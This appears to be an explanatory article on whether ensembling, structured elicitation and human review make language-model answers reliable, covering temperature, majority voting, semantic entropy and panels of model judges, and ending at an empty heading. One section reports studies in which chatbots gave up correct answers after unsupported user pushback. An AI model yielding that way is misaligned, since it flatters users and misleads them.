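# Combining models, structuring questions and adding human review: do they make language model answers reliable?

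## Unreliable answers and the three proposed remedies

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them factual questions much as they would use a search engine. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and an answer that never changes can still be wrong. *Consistency* is how often a system gives materially the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. *Accuracy* is how often the answer is correct when checked against a reference answer. Researchers have proposed three broad remedies: combining several answers or several models, fixing the form in which a model must answer, and sharing the judgement with people.

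Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing both properties in public in 2026. Google says that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that now appear by default in most of its searches, have 2.5 billion monthly users. Citing that figure, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* argues that the reliability of such answers matters as much to the public as the accuracy of broadcasters or government statistics. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked by hand several chatbots' repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested matters such as voter ID and asylum support. They judged the responses on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (balance on democratically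 important questions).

Many of the answers held up, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But as the report's title suggests, whether a reader got the right answer could depend on the day. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a chatbot that "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that made this mistake every day for ten weeks would get a perfect score for consistency while misleading readers elsewhere in the country.

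A daily test like this picks up several causes of change at once. The company may have replaced the model overnight, the chatbot's web search may have returned a different page, or the facts may have changed, in which case the reader wants a different answer. Even without these causes, the answers still vary because of how a model produces text.

### Sampling and temperature

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So an answer is one draw from a large set of possible answers, some much more likely than others. An early draw can decide the answer, because if the first word drawn is "No", the model computes everything after it from a text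 that already contains "No".

Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the highest-scoring token's probability to 87%, while raising it to 2 reduces that probability to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%, and software that offers a setting of zero takes the highest-scoring token each time.

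That should make the output repeatable, but often it doesn't, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracting the hundred billion billion gives 0 on a standard computer, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Calculating a model's scores involves an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling at that moment. The resulting discrepancies are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which token scores higher, and the two answers diverge from that token on.

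Developers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that a draw repeats on the same setup. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result "fixed randomness", meaning that the output is stable but still a single draw. They had three language models grade answers to a set of reasoning questions 100 times, changing only the seed. Agreement among the three graders was 17% on the worst pass and 100% on the best, with half of the passes between about 40% and 47%. A developer who had fixed the seed would have seen the result of only one pass. These were models of 2024 or earlier, so the spread may be out of date, but a fixed seed still gives only a single draw.

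### Four kinds of inconsistency

The simplest kind of unreliability is a model giving different answers when the same question is repeated. A model shown a photograph of coffee mugs and asked how many have no steam rising from them might answer "four" on one run and "five" on the next. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran 100 prompts ten times each through three small open models, and 756 of the 1,000 responses were unique. That figure overstates the problem because differently worded responses can mean the same thing, so the researchers asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. On prompts taken from real chatbot conversations, standard automatic measures of similarity matched those ratings only moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.70 depending on the model and the measure. This makes it hard to check automatically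 whether a model has given the same answer twice when the answer is longer than a word or a number.

Tasks with short, known answers avoid that difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 recent models six times each on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting objects, reading signs and reordering letters. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and had an estimated 97.5% chance of being right four times out of four. The lowest scorer, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 68.7% of single attempts. It had an 84% chance of being right at least once in four tries, but only a 53% chance of being right all four times. These rates do not describe everyday use, because the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed.

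A second kind of unreliability appears when a question is reworded or its multiple-choice options are reordered. A model might pick the correct option when it is listed first but a wrong one when the correct option is listed fourth. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty guarded against this by shuffling the candidate answers for each new question. Kelly and colleagues tested rewording by writing three variants of every task, with things renamed, clauses reordered or the layout of a picture altered. Some of these edits change the correct answer, so they test whether a model can do the same task again, which is slightly different from whether it gives the same answer.

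Models were much less reliable when they also had to solve variants of each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single attempts, but its chance of getting a task and all its variants right, four times each, was 63.0%. One wrong answer in sixteen was enough to fail, and refusals account for about four percentage points of the drop. Among the top 12 models, most task families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, and the model solved the other three on every run. So these models could do the task, but some detail of one version made them fail.

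The third kind is a contradiction between answers to different but logically linked questions. For example, a model might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and, in a fresh conversation, put the chance of no rain at 45%. These add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. Checking linked answers is especially useful because it can expose an error even when nobody knows the correct answer. A single response can also contradict itself. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. This count is approximate because a second language model classified the failures and people only spot-checked its classifications.

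The fourth kind occurs when the model gives a correct answer, the user objects without offering any evidence, and the model gives way. International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) covers research backed by UNESCO, the United Nations education and science agency, and University College London. All 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate after users challenged them. The "eventually" in the headline means that each model gave way at some point under pressure, which is a weaker finding than each model giving way every time.

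Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations containing repeated false statements. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, a pattern the team named "reverberation". All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. The University of Arizona's news office (2026), in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, also reports that four of the seven corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that never changed its answer would pass every pushback test but would be impossible to correct. Users need a model that changes its answer when, and only when, there is good reason to, and a count of changed answers does not separate justified changes from unjustified ones.

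### Random variation and systematic error

The difference between consistency and accuracy is clearest on a single question. Suppose four models each answer the question about the photograph of mugs ten times, and the correct answer is four.

| Model | Ten answers | Consistent? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "4" ten times | Yes | Always |
| B | "5" ten times | Yes | Never |
| C | "4" seven times, "5" twice, "3" once | No | Usually |
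| D | "5" six times, "4" three times, "3" once | No | Usually not |

Model C has random variation, so its answers scatter around the correct one. Model B has a systematic error, which recurs on every run. Model D has both.

Keeping only each model's most common answer removes the variation. C is then right every time, B does not change, and D gets worse, because it was right on three runs in ten and is now wrong on all of them. In general, if a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its expected accuracy on that question is $p$. Keeping only its most common answer changes that accuracy to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The procedure adds no information about mugs. Lowering the temperature has much the same limitation, and the likeliest token at each step does not always lead to the likeliest complete answer.

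A benchmark therefore needs more than one measure. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patients' electronic records, has three useful ones: average accuracy across repeated attempts, the share of cases that a system gets right on every attempt, and verdict agreement, which is the share of cases on which all attempts return the same verdict, correct or not. Model B in the table would score 100% on verdict agreement and zero on the other two.

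In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues traced about half of the shortfall in their strictest score, averaged over 18 models, to systematic failures, meaning prompts that a model failed on all six runs. The other half came from prompts that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others. The failures of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are more systematic. If each of its answers had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, it would get all sixteen answers in a family right about 70% of the time, but it does so 92.4% of the time. Its failures are concentrated in a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Very little random variation is left to remove, so giving it four attempts instead of one raises its chance of at least one correct answer by only a tenth of a percentage point.

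However, whether a failure counts as systematic depends on what the tester varies. A model that fails one prompt in all six runs looks like Model B, but in the same benchmark, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the other versions of the same task. Rewording the prompt would have shown that the model could do the task, while rerunning it would not.

Some errors survive rewording because they don't come from the model's choice of words. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots on current news, sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% the chatbot had failed to find sufficiently relevant material, and in another 33% it had answered from a related source with different facts. When a chatbot did retrieve a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. Errors were also more common in Hindi, where the five strongest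 systems were wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 5–8% in the other regions. If a search keeps returning the wrong article, asking again will mostly produce the same mistake in different words.

### What each remedy is meant to fix

Combining answers is the most direct way to reduce random variation. A developer can ask one model the same question many times and take a majority vote, which selects the most common answer. The set of answers is called an *ensemble*. An ensemble can also draw on several different models, which aims to cancel systematic errors that belong to one model and not to the others. This depends on low error correlation, which means that the models go wrong on different questions, but models sometimes fail on the same ones. In one family of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the models had little trouble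 with the other three.

Structured elicitation means asking for an answer under a fixed procedure or format, such as a rating scale, a set layout or several rounds of estimates. It is best suited to reducing the inconsistencies that come from wording and from linked answers. For example, a form that asks for the probability of rain and of no rain side by side, and requires them to add up to 100%, rules out the 115% forecast. This requirement does not ensure that the 70% was a good estimate. Some procedures are also meant to improve the estimates themselves, by making the model set out evidence or reconsider an estimate before it commits to one.

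Human review is meant to catch the systematic errors that a model repeats with every run and that other models may share. People can check every answer, or a routing rule can decide for each question whether to use the model's answer or a person's. Both arrangements depend on people being right where the model is wrong, and there is some reason to expect that they will be. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate tasks without aids. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. Human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64 across types of task, although the researchers had picked tasks that were likely to trip up models. People also made mistakes on these tasks. They were right 90.8% of the time in the final set,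 which included only tasks that at least three of the four had solved. A reviewer who can question a model can also persuade it to abandon a correct answer.

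## Asking one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer

The simplest ensemble uses a single model. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced one such method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), and draws many responses to the same question at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies. The user then takes a majority vote on the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. The researchers called the method *self-consistency* because it selects the answer on which the model's own responses most often agree.

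One of their examples asks how much a woman earns by selling her leftover eggs. The correct working ends with 9 eggs at $2 each, which makes $18. A response can subtract the eggs she eats and the eggs she bakes with in either order and still reach $18, while a response that skips a step or multiplies incorrectly could give almost any answer. The method relies on correct reasoning leading to the same answer more consistently than faulty reasoning does.

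In 2022, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, when it gave one answer at a temperature of zero. Taking the most common answer from 40 responses raised that to 74.4%. The weakest model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses that the model had rated as more probable, but the best version scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The method works best when answers are easy to match, such as numbers or option letters.

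### The jury theorem

The mathematics of voting is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the two assumptions behind his result. Each voter must have the same probability $p$ of being right, with $p$ above one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. For $n$ voters it is

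$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, and a developer takes five independent samples. The chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%. The most common answer is therefore right 68.3% of the time, which is better than a single answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the most common answer is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. With 101 samples, the 68.3% rises to about 98% and the 31.7% falls to about 2%.

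Voting makes the answers more consistent in both cases:

| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a five-sample vote | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| Chance that two single answers agree | 52% | 52% |
| Chance that two five-sample votes agree | 56.7% | 56.7% |

A tester who measured only agreement would see the same improvement in both columns and could not tell which model had become less accurate.

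With human voters, the assumption of independence is usually harder to defend than the assumption of competence. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and one convincing liar can mislead them all. Repeated samples from one model are independent once the model and the question are fixed, because each response comes from fresh random draws. The competence assumption fails instead, because a model that is right more often than not across a whole test can still be wrong more often than not on particular questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, juries face the same tension, because independence is plausible only after fixing the evidence that the jurors share, and when that evidence is misleading, the typical juror is probably wrong.

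The effect can be strong enough that voting lowers overall accuracy, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion. For example, a model might average 60% on a test of two-option questions because it is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 30% of the time on the hard half. A five-sample vote raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.1% but lowers it on the hard half to 16.3%, so the average falls to 57.7%.

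When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that the correct answer can win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are diverse. A correct answer at 30% would beat seven wrong answers at 10% each, but would lose to one wrong answer at 40%. The textbook also states that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples, which is too strong. More samples make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

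### Losses behind an average gain

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often a model's most likely answer is wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Bahuguna drew at least 64 responses per question from two small models and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single response.

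Voting raised the overall accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and of Meta's Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, even though it lowered Qwen's accuracy on 56.6% of the questions and Llama's on 65.7%. Overall accuracy still rose because the gains, though on fewer questions, were larger on average than the losses. If a model answers a question correctly 15% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 15 points. If it answers correctly 35% of the time and its wrong answers are spread thinly over many alternatives, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 65 points. Qwen's largest loss on a single question was 47 points, and its largest gain was about 66.

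These are small models, and Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than random guessing (25%), so the percentages should not carry over to current systems. But taking the most common answer can lower any model's accuracy on a question where its most likely answer is wrong, as it did for Model D with the mugs.

One possible fix is to vote only on questions where voting helps. Bahuguna calculated that using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would add 14 points to Qwen's single-answer accuracy. The real gain would more likely be 10 to 12 points, because the same samples were used both to choose the number and to score it. Bahuguna also tried a rule that works without the correct answers. It drew eight responses, accepted the most common answer if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise took the full 64-sample vote. It scored 36.8%,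 compared with 36.9% for always using 64 samples. The rule used 37% fewer samples but recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, because high agreement did not reliably identify the questions Qwen had got right.

### Gains and costs with newer models

Newer models make fewer mistakes for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one response, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The 15 responses used about 15 times as many tokens as one, and developers generally pay by the token. Loo considers this wasteful, which is reasonable for everyday use. But the error rate fell from one in 50 to one in 250, which could be worth the money where mistakes have serious consequences.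 Three responses achieved three quarters of the improvement at about a fifth of the cost of 15.

The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 responses on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. Loo ran that model on 250 questions, so the gain is one question. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at around 10 responses and fell slightly after 15. Loo attributes the decline to stray wrong answers that the second model failed to filter out, but with so few questions it could easily be chance.

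*Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a vote over only three responses lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of common sense, and by 2.5 points on GPQA, at roughly triple the cost. Developers can avoid some of that cost by stopping sampling as soon as the answers converge. According to Loo, one such method from 2023 used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

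Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. This training might make voting less useful only by making the model more accurate, or it might also change the kind of errors that remain. To separate the two, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing anything else about the model. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, two Olmo models that reason and two Gemma models that do not. Each of these eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times.

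On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. Most of that difference arises because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with. They were right on about 95–96% of single answers, compared with 84–90% for the others. Voting cut the error rate by about a quarter in both groups.

With reasoning on, however, wrong answers matched each other more often. Two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem from the smaller Qwen3 model matched 51% of the time, compared with 38% with reasoning off. The figure rose in all ten such comparisons, including when Althoubi counted only problems that both settings got wrong at least twice. This weakens the assumption that faulty reasoning leads to scattered wrong answers. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were right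 also fell, from 36.9% to 13.6%. That left fewer problems on which scattered errors could matter, which roughly cancelled out the effect of the increased matching. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test significantly beat a plain count.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Developers can also use repeated answers to detect guessing, even when the most common answer is wrong. If ten responses give six different answers, the model is probably guessing, and a developer can withhold the answer, run a web search or pass the question to a person, as Google DeepMind did in a fact-checking experiment.

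For numbers and option letters, the share of responses that back the winning answer is a simple measure of agreement. Free text needs a measure that treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised program judges. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form, if a fraction $P(C_i)$ of the answers falls in group $C_i$, it is

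$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

If ten differently worded answers all mean Paris, they form one group and the entropy is 0. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. If six of ten answers gave one variant and four gave the other, the entropy would be 0.67. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of 2.30.

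Researchers often score such a warning by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect warning scores 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that counted any difference in wording as uncertainty. The models in those tests are now old. The grouping of answers by meaning can also go wrong, and in one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

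How far agreement can be trusted depends heavily on the task. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for the Qwen3 models. Reliability is harder to judge on multiple-choice questions, partly because a lucky guess looks the same as knowledge. Althoubi estimated that 53% of one Gemma model's correct answers on GPQA were lucky guesses, which would keep the AUROC of any warning based on the model's own output below 0.74.

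Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a more serious problem on GPQA: when at least 80% of the responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong 28% of the time at the same level of agreement. The study analysed 265,000 responses collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course, with 50 responses for each question a person ran. GPT-4.1 passed the 80% mark on more than three quarters of its GPQA results, so the threshold filtered out very little. Part of the agreement arose because a model can favour an option's position on every run, whatever the option contains. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the course did not record which version each person used, although a smaller rerun on a fixed version showed the same overconfidence.

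### Errors that every sample repeats

Neither voting nor a measure of spread can catch a mistake that the model repeats every time, because the vote is unanimous and the entropy is zero, as they would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed their method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have changed them.

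*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 further samples. On science questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for these repeated errors. A score below 0.5 means that semantic entropy rated the repeated errors as slightly less likely to be wrong than the correct answers, some of which varied. A low score was expected, since the researchers chose these errors because they did not vary. More informatively, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so a larger share of their errors were ones that resampling cannot reveal.

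A small classifier trained on Llama's internal activity helped only partly with the repeated errors, scoring 0.79 on them compared with 0.92 on the varying ones. Adding the activity of a second model as it processed the same answer raised the score on repeated errors to 0.87. A different model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen repeated an error.

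### Pooling samples from several models

In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divided a total of about 40 responses equally among the models in a team. They pooled the responses, took the most common answer and calculated the semantic entropy of the whole pool.

In the earlier example of the coffee mug photograph, the correct answer is four. Suppose three models each respond 13 times, and one answers "five" every time. On its own, that model would look certain. If each of the others answers "four" ten times, "five" twice and "three" once, the combined responses contain 20 votes for "four" and 17 for "five". The most common answer is correct, and the close vote is a sign of a problem. If one of the other models also answered "five" every time, the wrong answer would win easily.

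The researchers drew their teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions covering reasoning, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They compared each team with its own members, giving each member as many responses as the whole team. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% were more accurate than their best member. The average improvement over the best member was 1.3%, which would raise an accuracy of 75% to 76%. The average improvement over the median member was 3.7%, which is arguably the fairer comparison for a developer who doesn't know in advance which model suits the task. Teams also often cost less, because some of the responses came from cheaper models.

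The results depended heavily on which models were in the team. Of 1,000 teams picked at random, 66% were still more accurate than their best member, but only 8% were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Weak models often disagreed with correct answers, which made those answers look doubtful. Till and colleagues also note that on a specialised topic, a single model with the right answer can be outvoted by several that repeat the same false one.

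## Nine models as a panel of judges

Developers increasingly use language models to check the output of other language models, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A model that grades, labels or compares texts is called a *model judge*. Any one judge may be biased, for example toward its own writing, so some developers take a majority vote among several different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the extra judges improve such a panel.

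The nine judges were two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All date from 2024 or 2025. Each labelled the same items once, at a temperature of zero.

### The labelling task

In a language-inference task, a judge reads two pieces of text and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). One item pairs a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones with the statement "A woman is listening to music." Of 100 people who labelled it, 93 chose neutral, presumably because the headphones might be silent or playing something else. The other seven chose entailment, which is therefore the wrong answer.

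The 100 labels come from ChaosNLI, a collection introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) and built from three older datasets. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, contain items like the one about headphones. The third, AlphaNLI, gives two observations and asks which of two events better explains what happened between them. For example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess. Did a thief break in, or did her husband close the window?

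Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset and treated the most common human label as correct. That is reasonable for the headphones, but less so for an item about a parachutist on which people split 50–50. Such items are common in the MNLI and SNLI samples because Nie and colleagues chose ones on which the five original labellers had split three to two. They had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each dataset. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 97% of AlphaNLI items and 94% of SNLI items, but only 86% of MNLI items. A model marked wrong on an MNLI item may therefore have given the answer that a large minority of people chose.

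### Counting effective votes

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. On MNLI the average over all 36 pairs was 0.391. Two judges that are each wrong on a third of the items, close to the panel's average, would both be wrong on 11% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 20% with a correlation of 0.391.

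Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so count for less than the same number of strangers. If each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation is $\bar\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

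$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges would barely help. Five judges provide 1.95 votes and a hundred would provide 2.52, while the limit for any number of judges is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. This limit assumes the new judges' errors are as strongly correlated as the old ones', so a sufficiently different judge could raise it.

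The formula also counts correlation that arises only because some items are harder for everyone. Kohli drew ten of the human labels for each item at random and applied the same formula. Ten people provided 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, even though random draws share no bias. So 2.18 votes is a poor result for nine judges, but it is fairer to compare it with the roughly five or six votes that nine people would provide on MNLI than with nine.

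Changes to the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

### The panel against its best member

To estimate how accurate a panel of independent judges would be, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused each label with each of the others, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated each judge's vote by drawing at random from that record, independently of the other judges' votes, and took the majority. Repeating this 10,000 times per item gave the accuracy in the last column.

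| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI the panel beat its best member by two items in 1,000, which could easily be chance. On the other two datasets it did clearly worse than its best member. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

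The 22-point gap between the real and simulated panels on MNLI probably overstates what greater independence could achieve, because the simulated judges matched the human majority on 94% of items, while a second group of 100 people matched it on only 86%. But disputed labels can't fully explain the panel's shortfall. Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two chatbot responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The panel scored 92.7%, its best member 95.5% and the simulated independent judges 99.5%.

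A developer can identify the best judge only by checking the judges' verdicts against known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong label. About half of the errors were items wrongly labelled as contradictions, although contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

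All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong label. Every judge was also wrong on the remaining 22 of the 51 items that none of them got right, but there they split between the two wrong labels, so a developer would at least have had their disagreement as a warning.

Unanimity is a useful sign that a verdict is right, but it doesn't make the verdict nearly certain. When the judges disagreed at all, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. When they all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, several hundred times the rate of about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent.

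Agreement among repeated answers from a single model can be even less reliable. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each question from a small medical question-answering system. On the MedQA medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions and were wrong for 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The tasks and models differ too much from Kohli's for a direct comparison, but in both studies a developer who accepted every unanimous answer would have accepted many errors.

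*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every member of a panel agrees on the same wrong answer. It also finds that a panel of different models whose errors overlap little can be more accurate than repeated samples from one model, even when the members are equally accurate on their own. But agreement among the repeated samples can be a better guide to which answers are right. The better choice depends on whether a developer mainly wants more correct answers or a more reliable warning that an answer may be wrong.

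The medical system needed information from outside the vote to detect some of the unanimous errors. It searched for evidence against its own answer, then answered again using that evidence. Its wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3–5.5% for its correct ones. The researchers combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The resulting filter reduced the error rate among unanimous answers on MedQA from 13.4% to 9.0%, but it withheld 45% of those answers.

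### Why weighting the votes helped so little

Kohli tried three ways of giving more weight to the more reliable judges. The simplest, weighting each judge by its accuracy, raised the panel's MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so their weights were too similar for even the four best judges to outvote the other five. The weights could change the outcome only on the 11 items where the vote was tied.

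Another method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no correct answers because it estimates each judge's typical mistakes from how the judges agree with one another. It works poorly when judges share errors, because a judge that is wrong along with the majority looks reliable. The method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed about 11% of the 7.6-point gap to the simulated independent judges. This was the best result from any method that Kohli considered stable.

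The third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the weights matched chance patterns in the items used to set them.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from judges that provide about two. No set of weights can correct an item on which all nine judges are wrong, but the 11% describes the methods Kohli tested and isn't a limit on weighting in general. Using only the best judge is also a weighting scheme, with a weight of 1 for that judge and 0 for the other eight. On SNLI it closed 6.5 points of the 14-point gap, or 46%. Finding the best judge requires enough checked answers, but so does weighting by accuracy.

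### An earlier panel that did better

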